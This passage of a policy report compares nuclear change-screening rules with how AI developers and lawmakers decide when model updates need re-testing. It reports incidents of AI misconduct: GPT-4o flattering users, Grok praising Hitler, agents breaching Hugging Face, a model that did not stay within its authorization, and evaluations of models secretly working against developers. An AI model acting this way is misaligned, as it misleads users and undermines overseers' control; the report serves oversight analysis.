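The NRC may also have fewer experienced people to apply the new rules. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May 2026 that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks," according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. The White House budget for 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time positions. Judging whether a licensee's PRA or validation program is good enough takes specialists, although supporters could argue that a smaller staff has more reason to leave minor changes to licensees. NRC's *Draft Interim Staff Guidance* (2026), on how staff should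 review risk assessments, was still open for comment when the agency announced it in August.

### Progress toward a final rule

The NRC published the proposal in the *Federal Register* on July 16, 2026, and took comments until August 31. Nieh said in July that the target was for the commissioners to review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027. In August the NRC estimated that the final rule would appear in December. By mid-November the changes to 50.59 were still only proposed, and licensees had to use the 1999 criteria.

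By then the agency had finished other rules under the executive order. One of them, published on November 3, sets strict deadlines for contested hearings and puts most license amendments on a track that usually follows a 12-month schedule, with a faster track for some simple ones. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the rule applies to proceedings announced on or after December 3. If it works as intended, applying for an amendment will delay licensees less, so they will have less reason to avoid applying in a close case.

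Another rule would narrow the role of the committee that criticized the guidance on 50.59(e). The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the rule would limit the committee to reviews required by law and to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The committee would also lose its authority to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days, but the Commission could still ask it for a particular study. The NRC published the rule on November 17, and it will take effect in February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections.

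## How AI developers decide which updates to re-test, 2023 to 2026

Nuclear licensees judge their changes by criteria the NRC wrote, but AI developers mostly write their own, in documents called frontier safety frameworks. A framework names capabilities that could cause very serious harm, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and describes the tests and safeguards the developer will use as its models approach them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. Eleven other companies followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on these documents. Nine of 12 frameworks cover how often the developer will test, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

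### Kinds of update

The biggest change is a new training run, which produces new weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds). A developer can also train a released model further, for example on users' ratings of its answers. Outsiders often cannot tell from the version number which of these happened. OpenAI made five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year, mostly to adjust its personality and helpfulness.

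Developers can change a model's instructions without retraining it. Most chatbots receive a page or more of text from the developer before each conversation, with instructions on what tone to take and which subjects to avoid. An engineer can rewrite this text in minutes, and a developer may do so several times a week.

Adding a tool, such as web search or the ability to run code, also does not change the model's weights, but it may let the model do things that earlier tests did not cover. For this reason, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do.

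Safeguards change often because people keep finding ways around them. Many developers use classifiers, separate models meant to detect and block dangerous requests. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to retrain its classifiers regularly on newly discovered tricks, and to adjust the model's instructions if it had no immediate fix (Anthropic, 2026). A long review before each of these changes would leave a known weakness open, but a retrained classifier may miss something the old one caught.

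Developers usually announce new models, but they often change instructions and classifiers without telling anyone, so the public cannot count these smaller updates.

### Anthropic's triggers

Under the first version of its policy, Anthropic had to reassess its models after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after three months of other improvements. Effective compute combines the amount of computation in a training run with the efficiency of the training method. Doubling both, for example, would raise effective compute fourfold and require a reassessment.

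In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Anthropic also disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late and that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

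Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version, in force since July 8, contains neither the compute multiple nor the six months. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report covering all its public models every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish an analysis of an individual model in two situations:

- It publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than "all models for which we have publicly analyzed risks" from chemical and biological weapons, automated research or high-stakes misalignment. The last of these means an AI system working against its developers where it could do great damage.
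- It determines that a model in use inside the company could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those of every model it has publicly analyzed. It then has 30 days to publish.

These rules govern when Anthropic must publish an analysis, but let Anthropic choose the tests. Anthropic compares a new model with models whose risks it has already analyzed publicly, so a series of small, unanalyzed upgrades should eventually add up to a significant one. The policy does not define "significantly" with a number. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about the model.

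Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has become dangerous. It also argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace. The second argument is about whether to pause after finding a risk, and does not justify looking for risks less often.

The rule for changes to safeguards is looser. Anthropic promises either to keep its safeguards as its last Risk Report describes them or to track and report noteworthy changes, generally in a later report, so the public may not learn of a change until months afterward. Anthropic also promises a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk.

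Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy, five of them between February and July 2026. Its board must approve each version, and Anthropic publishes what changed.

### OpenAI's triggers

The first version of OpenAI's framework, which OpenAI (2023) described as a "living document," called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. The version of April 2025 has no such number. It covers any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold," unless OpenAI has already documented safeguards for the resulting risks. The thresholds, High and Critical, apply to three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI gives four examples of what the framework covers:

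- "every frontier model" that it plans to release
- any AI agent that represents a "substantial increase in the capability frontier," including important ones in internal use only
- any "significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model," such as letting customers train it further, if the earlier safety reports no longer fit the model afterward
- "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability" (a distilled model is a smaller one trained to imitate a larger one)

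The last example is difficult to apply, because OpenAI has to measure an update's capabilities to discover that they have risen unexpectedly. According to a footnote, if OpenAI fine-tunes or distills a model that was below the High threshold, the new version ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI's own leaders, decides whether the framework applies.

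Once the framework applies, the model goes through automated tests. The advisory group can then ask for slower tests, such as trials by outside experts or in a laboratory. OpenAI adopted this process because it was releasing models more often, and because advances in reasoning could add capabilities with less training than before.

Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has also imposed checks during training. In July, its agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or test in which a model could use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that monitoring would now cover all such training and testing for its stronger models. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected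 to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computation as the work being monitored.

In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and proposed requiring developers to document a safety argument before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. By November the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before its release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Each review happens when a model is about to enter a new stage, so nobody has to decide first whether the model has become much more capable.

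### Google DeepMind's triggers

Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, has published four versions of its framework since May 2024. In the first version, it aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. By February 2025, it intended to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly," along with any that could show "an exceptional increase in capabilities over previous models."

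Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, called for a risk assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions of the model needed another assessment if they had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. In April 2026, the company added a set of "tracked" capability levels to the critical levels it already used (*Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026). In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Frontier Risk welcomed the new levels but found the governance section thin and the framework still reliant on the company's internal judgment.

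| Developer | First trigger | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 times the effective compute, or 3 months of other improvements (2023) | Model "significantly more capable" than any already analyzed in public (2026) |
| OpenAI | More than 2 times the effective compute, or a major breakthrough (2023) | "Plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks existing safeguards do not address (2025) |
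| Google DeepMind | 6 times the effective compute, or 3 months of fine-tuning (2024) | First release of a model, then versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance (2025) |

All three companies first used a multiple of effective compute as the trigger for re-testing, and later dropped it. They had a good technical reason, because a compute trigger would miss the large gains in capability that developers can now get from comparatively little extra training, or from new tools and instructions, which use no training compute. But a number was harder to argue with. An employee who thought an upgrade needed testing could once point to a calculation, and now has to persuade colleagues that the upgrade is "significant."

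### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The model praised bad ideas, encouraged impulsive decisions and endorsed people's anger and doubts. A week later, OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes, including a new training signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main signal that had limited flattery, probably because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

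Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard automated evaluations and safety tests and gave the new version to a small share of users, who seemed to like it. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured flattery. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the good figures than to these impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

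OpenAI staff changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 to reduce the flattery. The next day they began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. OpenAI said it would treat behavior problems as reasons to block a release, give more weight to testers' impressions, and add tests for flattery. It also admitted that it had not announced the update properly because it expected the effects to be subtle.

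The Preparedness Framework would not have prevented this, because it covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a flattering chatbot falls far below all of its thresholds. A re-testing trigger based on capability does not catch an update that makes a model behave worse without changing its capabilities much.

### GPT-4.1 and the missing system card

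On April 14, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card, a company's report on a model's safety tests. An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get a system card (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025).

Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, expanded on this in May, when GPT-4.1 came to ChatGPT. He wrote that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was less intelligent than o3, which OpenAI had already assessed. GPT-4.1 had also done about as well as GPT-4o on the standard safety tests. OpenAI began publishing such results on a web page the same month.

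Outside researchers had meanwhile tested GPT-4.1 themselves. Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, found that after training on insecure computer code, GPT-4.1 gave harmful or hostile answers more often than GPT-4o with the same training. SplxAI, a security company, ran about 1,000 simulated conversations and found that GPT-4.1 strayed off topic and allowed misuse more often than GPT-4o. Neither result shows that GPT-4.1 was dangerous as released, but Evans's finding was relevant to how customers might use the model, because they could train it on their own data.

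OpenAI's argument is reasonable for risks that grow with intelligence. If o3 could not help an amateur build a weapon, a weaker model probably could not either. The argument is less convincing for a model's tendency to follow harmful requests, because a less intelligent model may follow them more readily. OpenAI had tested this too, but customers could not verify that for a month.

### Grok's instructions in May and July 2025

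Changes to instructions caused two failures at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok answers posts on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The company said that someone, whom it did not name, had bypassed the usual review and changed Grok's instructions at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic.

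xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, to stop employees from changing them without review and to monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock. Less than two months later, on July 8, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler."

According to xAI, an update the night before had restored old instructions. These instructions described Grok as unafraid to offend politically correct people and told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. When users posted extremist views, Grok imitated them. The instructions were active for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot's replies on X. Its engineers then removed the old code and ran experiments to identify which lines had been responsible.

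xAI stressed that the fault was independent of the underlying language model, which is correct, but it also means that testing the model alone would not have revealed it. A test of the complete chatbot on a few hundred hostile posts might well have done so within an hour. The May change presents a harder problem, since whoever made it avoided the review in which such a test would have taken place.

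### From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

Anthropic repeated part of its assessment for a point release, the upgrade from Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) to Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Its policy at the time set a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic had to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue goals of its own.

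Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6 against this threshold again and determined that the model did not cross it. But in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the company acknowledged that this was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had therefore committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on February 10, 2026.

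Both models ran under ASL-3, a set of protections against misuse and theft that Anthropic had introduced with an earlier model in May 2025. Reusing them is sensible if the new model poses the same kinds of threat, although a more capable model may also be better at getting around protections designed for its predecessor. As it had promised, Anthropic wrote a sabotage report whether or not the model had crossed the relevant threshold, so it did not have to rely on a threshold that it could no longer measure well.

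A specialized model's cybersecurity rating can also rise from one generation to the next. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Cyber "High", but in November 2026 it rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical", according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The new model is designed to find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI gave it to a small group of vetted customers first.

### The release that OpenAI stopped

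OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was the first model the company had rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a suitably equipped model with this rating can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-defended targets without step-by-step human direction.

OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do in internal tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported this on September 28, and Reuters summarized the report in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In November, OpenAI named the model as an example of one it was holding back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

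This is the best evidence that a developer's own screening can stop an important release. OpenAI gave up a launch that was a few weeks away, without an order from a regulator. The model had failed a test of its behavior, a kind of test that OpenAI lacked for flattery in 2025. Since August the company had required stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended.

However, the circumstances were unusual. OpenAI was under close scrutiny after the Hugging Face breach, and a model that exceeds its authority is obviously dangerous when it can also break into well-protected systems. The decision is therefore weak evidence of how the company would treat a doubtful result when it was under less scrutiny, or in an update that looked too small to need the test. Outsiders also have no list of the models that passed with similar but milder problems.

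### Outside evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to hosting independent evaluators with the same access as employees. He made the pledge in an essay arguing that developers should control the pace of AI progress. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day to match it.

Until then, Anthropic had required outside review of its Risk Reports only in narrow circumstances. Under the July version of its policy, review is mandatory if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can also request a review. Anthropic described outside review as an experiment because no established organizations or procedures for it existed. About once a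 year, the company also commissions a separate outside check on whether it has followed the policy's procedures.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their assignments. METR will run two assessments of alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

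Apollo is sending six people for four months. They will have access to selected models, including unreleased ones, and to training data and records of suspicious behavior. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's two public reports, but may not remove a finding because it is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

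In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praised the choice of organizations but argued that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made the same criticism in an NPR report, which Head Topics reposted as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

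OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. It also presented the program as part of its commitments under the White House accord that it and other companies signed in September.

The critics are right that the evaluators have less access than employees. An employee can hear about a problem by chance, as a colleague of the testers who doubted the GPT-4o update could have, but an evaluator with a fixed list of contacts has to know whom to ask. Still, the evaluators can inspect training data and unreleased models, which gives them far more information than a published system card. Their assignments focus on training, internal use and the quality of OpenAI's tests, and none is specifically to check the updates that OpenAI decided did not need testing.

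## Legal rules for changed AI systems, 2017 to 2026

AI developers decide for themselves when to re-test a language model, but a company that sells an AI program for reading medical scans must follow the regulator's criteria. Each time it retrains the program, it must decide whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to review the new version before doctors use it. As under 50.59, the company makes this decision itself, and the regulator can check it later. The FDA can also approve some future changes in advance.

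The European Union and three US states have passed laws that cover changes to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. None of these laws requires a regulator to approve an update before its release.

### When changed medical software goes back to the FDA

Most moderate-risk medical devices reach the US market through a premarket notification, known as a 510(k). The manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and the FDA clears it. Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), the manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, and for any major change in its intended use.

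The FDA issued guidance on how to apply this regulation in 1997. According to the law firm Sidley (2017), the agency first tried to update it in 2011, but manufacturers claimed the new guidance would vastly increase the number of submissions, and Congress withdrew it by legislation the next year. Nuclear licensees had made a similar complaint in 1997 about the NRC's literal reading of 50.59.

The FDA tried again in October 2017 with two guides, one on device changes in general and one on software, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017). RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, summarized the main tests in the draft software guide, and the FDA kept them in the final version. A change probably needs no new 510(k) if it only strengthens cybersecurity or only returns the device to its last FDA-cleared specifications. It probably needs one if it could create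 or alter a hazardous situation, requires a new risk control measure, or affects the device's clinical performance. In the final guide, the tests on hazards apply only where the harm could be significant.

The manufacturer compares each change with the version the FDA last cleared, so small changes add up. Suppose a program missed 5 tumors in every 100 when the FDA cleared it, and three updates each add one more. For the third update, the manufacturer has to justify a rise from 5 to 8. Under 50.59, which compares each change with the latest version, it would have to justify only a rise from 7 to 8.

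A manufacturer that decides against a new 510(k) records its reasons in its own files, where FDA inspectors can read them. If the inspectors disagree, the company has been selling a device without the required clearance. The FDA can then send a warning letter and, in serious cases, ask a court to order the devices seized.

### Changes approved in advance

The 2017 tests are awkward for AI because a company usually retrains a program to improve its clinical performance, and a change in clinical performance can require a new 510(k). A company that retrained its program every few months could spend much of its time waiting for clearance.

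The FDA proposed a solution in a 2019 discussion paper, according to *A decade of review in global regulation and research*, a history of the rules on AI devices. A manufacturer would describe its planned updates in the original application, and the FDA would approve the device and the plan together. Congress gave this a legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer doesn't need a new submission for a change that follows an approved predetermined change control plan, but the device must be safe and effective without the planned changes. Other manufacturers that use the device as the comparison for their own 510(k)s must use the version that the FDA reviewed, not one changed under the plan.

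The FDA published draft guidance on the plans in April 2023 and a final version on December 4, 2024, which King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024) found largely consistent with the draft. It reissued the guidance on August 18, 2025, and *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current version. A plan has three parts:

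- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining on scans from a new brand of scanner.
- The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers the collection of data, retraining, performance tests with their pass marks, and the way an update reaches users.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change. It also considers how the changes affect one another and what they would do to the device together.

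A surgeons' white paper, *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, argues that without such plans, regulation could delay improvements that patients need. But a plan covers only the changes it lists. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a plan does not give a manufacturer blanket permission to let a device learn on its own, add new uses or replace the model without restriction. If a change falls outside the plan, the manufacturer applies the ordinary tests for whether a new submission is needed.

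The FDA therefore approves specific changes to a specific device and the tests those changes must pass. The NRC's 2026 proposal on methods of evaluation would go further by letting a licensee with an approved program adopt methods that nobody had thought of when the NRC approved the program.

### An update to Fibresolve

Fibresolve is a program that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, without a surgical biopsy. The FDA authorized it and its change control plan at the same time through the De Novo route, which is for devices with no equivalent on the market. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under that plan.

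The plan uses older terms from the 2019 discussion paper. Its "pre-specifications" define the types of change allowed, and its "algorithm change protocol" sets out how the developers must make and test them. The updated program had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it correctly clears). The developers could use each patient's data for only one of retraining, tuning and final testing, because testing a program on patients whose data helped build it can inflate its score. They also had to show that the update performed no worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients.

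The fixed targets for overall accuracy limit how far a series of updates can lower it, much as the dose ceilings do under 50.59. The subgroup test gives less protection because it compares each version only with the one before. Such tests usually allow a small drop to account for chance. If the allowance were, hypothetically, 2 percentage points, five updates could lower accuracy for a small group of patients by 10 points while the overall results still met their targets. A plan can prevent this by also setting a minimum accuracy for each subgroup.

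The FDA did not have to review the results before doctors used the new version. It had approved the tests and the pass marks, so the developers had much less room for judgment than a nuclear engineer deciding whether an increase is "more than minimal." They could still have made mistakes running the tests, and probably only an inspection or a problem in use would reveal those mistakes.

### How common the plans are

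Most AI medical devices still have no predetermined change control plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the public summaries of 168 devices that the FDA cleared or approved in 2024, and found plans for 28 of them, or 16.7 percent. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anesthesiology. US manufacturers had 17 of the plans. The other 11 came from eight countries, including three from Israel and two from France.

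These figures may understate current use, since nearly all of the 168 manufacturers applied before the FDA finished its guidance. Some companies may also prefer to submit a new 510(k) for an occasional update, because a plan requires them to decide years ahead what they will want to change.

Outsiders would find it hard to check how updates affect different groups of patients. Only 77 of the 168 summaries gave any information about the sex, race or ethnicity of the people whose data the manufacturer used.

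### Planned and unplanned changes in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also treats planned changes more leniently, but usually without a regulator reviewing the plan. This applies to high-risk AI systems, such as programs that rank job applicants. Before selling such a system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment showing that it meets the Act's requirements. For most uses, the provider does this assessment itself.

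A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after its sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation are not substantial. The duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply in December 2026.

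The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, most of which have applied since August 2025. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body.

In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its first large training run as part of that model's lifecycle. OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o, for example, would not have created new models under this approach. The developer's duties continue through every update, even one it calls minor. But the guidelines do not specify how large an update must be before the developer has to repeat its tests.

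According to the Commission, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold is 10<sup>25</sup>. Ordinary fine-tuning needs far less, and very little training can remove many of a model's safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind dropped compute multiples from their own policies for similar reasons.

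#### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, gives the details on re-testing. A developer that signs the part on safety gives the Commission's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that a change has materially undermined this explanation. More training, new tools or a large increase in the computing power the model uses to answer can do this. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model.

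The Code sets lighter requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one its developer has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must introduce no materially different ways of causing harm, score no higher on tests of dangerous capability, and have no known difference in design or safeguards likely to increase the risk. The developer can then release it without hiring independent evaluators, which the Code otherwise generally requires.

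This is the closest equivalent to 50.59's screening in the rules for general-purpose models. The written criteria cover safeguards as well as capabilities. The developer normally compares its model with one that has been fully assessed, so small increases should not accumulate unnoticed. The developer judges whether its model qualifies, but the AI Office receives the reasoning in the model's report, whereas the NRC normally sees only brief summaries of 50.59 evaluations.

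The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### "Substantially modified" in three states

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to ZwillGen, a law firm. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports. Illinois enacted its law on July 6. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on January 1, 2027, so only California's applied in December 2026.

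All three laws cover "frontier models," defined as models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so an update can bring a model under the laws. For example, a model trained with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations becomes a frontier model if its developer later adds 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, for a total of 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the section of SB 53 reproduced by Public.Law, requires a developer to publish a transparency report whenever it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Every developer must give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators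 were involved. The other two states copied these provisions almost word for word.

None of the laws defines "substantially modified." A large developer must publish a safety framework and explain in it how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. It must then follow the framework, and the state can fine it if it does not. The laws do not set a minimum for how strict the developer's test for changes must be, and the developer can loosen the test if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers must also report on modified models, but they do not have to publish a test.

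The wording would probably have missed two of the failures of 2025. Grok praised Hitler after xAI changed its instructions, but the laws define a frontier model by its training, so xAI could reasonably have argued that it had not modified the model. OpenAI did retrain GPT-4o before it began flattering users, but expected the effects to be subtle and so might not have considered the change substantial. GPT-4.1, by contrast, was a new model. If it took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, a law like SB 53 would have required a report on the day of its release, whether or not OpenAI thought it was at the frontier.

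Companies that build on other developers' models are mostly exempt. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company is not a frontier developer in New York if it only uses, hosts or builds applications on someone else's model. Such a company does not have to report adding a tool to the model, even if the tool makes the model more dangerous.

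#### Approval and registration

A developer may publish its report on the day it releases the model, so the state has no chance to object first. The closest requirement to a license is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts but does not describe the model. The developer does not have to file a new statement when it updates the model.

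The same office may write regulations to implement the law, and might be able to use this power to define a substantial modification. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an early draft of the California law would have let the Attorney General revise key definitions, but under the final law the Department of Technology can only recommend revisions to the legislature.

| Law | Trigger | Who judges it | Approval beforehand | Later checks | Maximum penalty |
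|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (not yet applicable) | Unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | Provider | New conformity assessment, usually by the provider itself | National authorities | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU, models with systemic risk (since August 2025) | Under the Code, a change that undermines the case for accepting the risks; for other companies, over a third of the original compute | Developer or modifying company | None | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
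| California (since January 2026) | "Substantially modified" | Developer, by its own test | None | No routine audit; Attorney General can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York (from January 2027) | "Substantially modified" | Developer, by its own test | None | No routine audit; Attorney General can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat |
| Illinois (from January 2027) | "Substantially modified" | Developer, by its own test | None | Yearly outside audit from 2028; Attorney General can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat |

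The state penalties are small for the companies concerned. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would risk at most $1 million (0.01 percent of revenue) for a first violation, compared with as much as $300 million in the EU.

### The Illinois audits

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and reports, and examines the developer's internal controls. The Act does not require the auditor to test a model, so the audits are narrower than the safety audits of models that the firm describes.

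From January 1, 2028, every large developer must hire an auditor each year. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must describe any material departure from the requirements. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

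The auditor could review updates that the developer decided not to report, since the framework must describe how the developer makes that decision. But the Illinois law does not require developers to record why they judged an update too small to report. Unless a developer's own framework requires such records, an auditor may find nothing to examine, as happened to NRC inspectors when licensees had never evaluated their changes.

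Developers must report on substantially modified models from January 2027, but Illinois does not require them to publish a framework until 2028. For the first year, the state will in practice depend on the tests developers publish for California.

### Possible federal law

Congress could still replace these rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on December 2 that the country had no comprehensive federal law on AI. The leading proposal in the House is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 for developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The provisions on modified models fall under risk transparency.

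Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed in November that states be allowed to keep laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not yet released the full text. Illinois has prepared for a federal law by letting developers comply with it instead of the state's requirements, but only if the federal law includes audits at least as strict as the state's.

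## Would a rule like 50.59 work for AI model updates?

None of the laws on general-purpose models requires developers to get approval before releasing an update. Many researchers want stricter rules and often look to nuclear regulation as an example. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Much of this literature concerns weapons, rivalry between states and international agreements. More recently, some researchers have written about safety regulation within a single country, and Hatz found them fairly optimistic that AI regulators could adapt what has worked in nuclear power and aviation.

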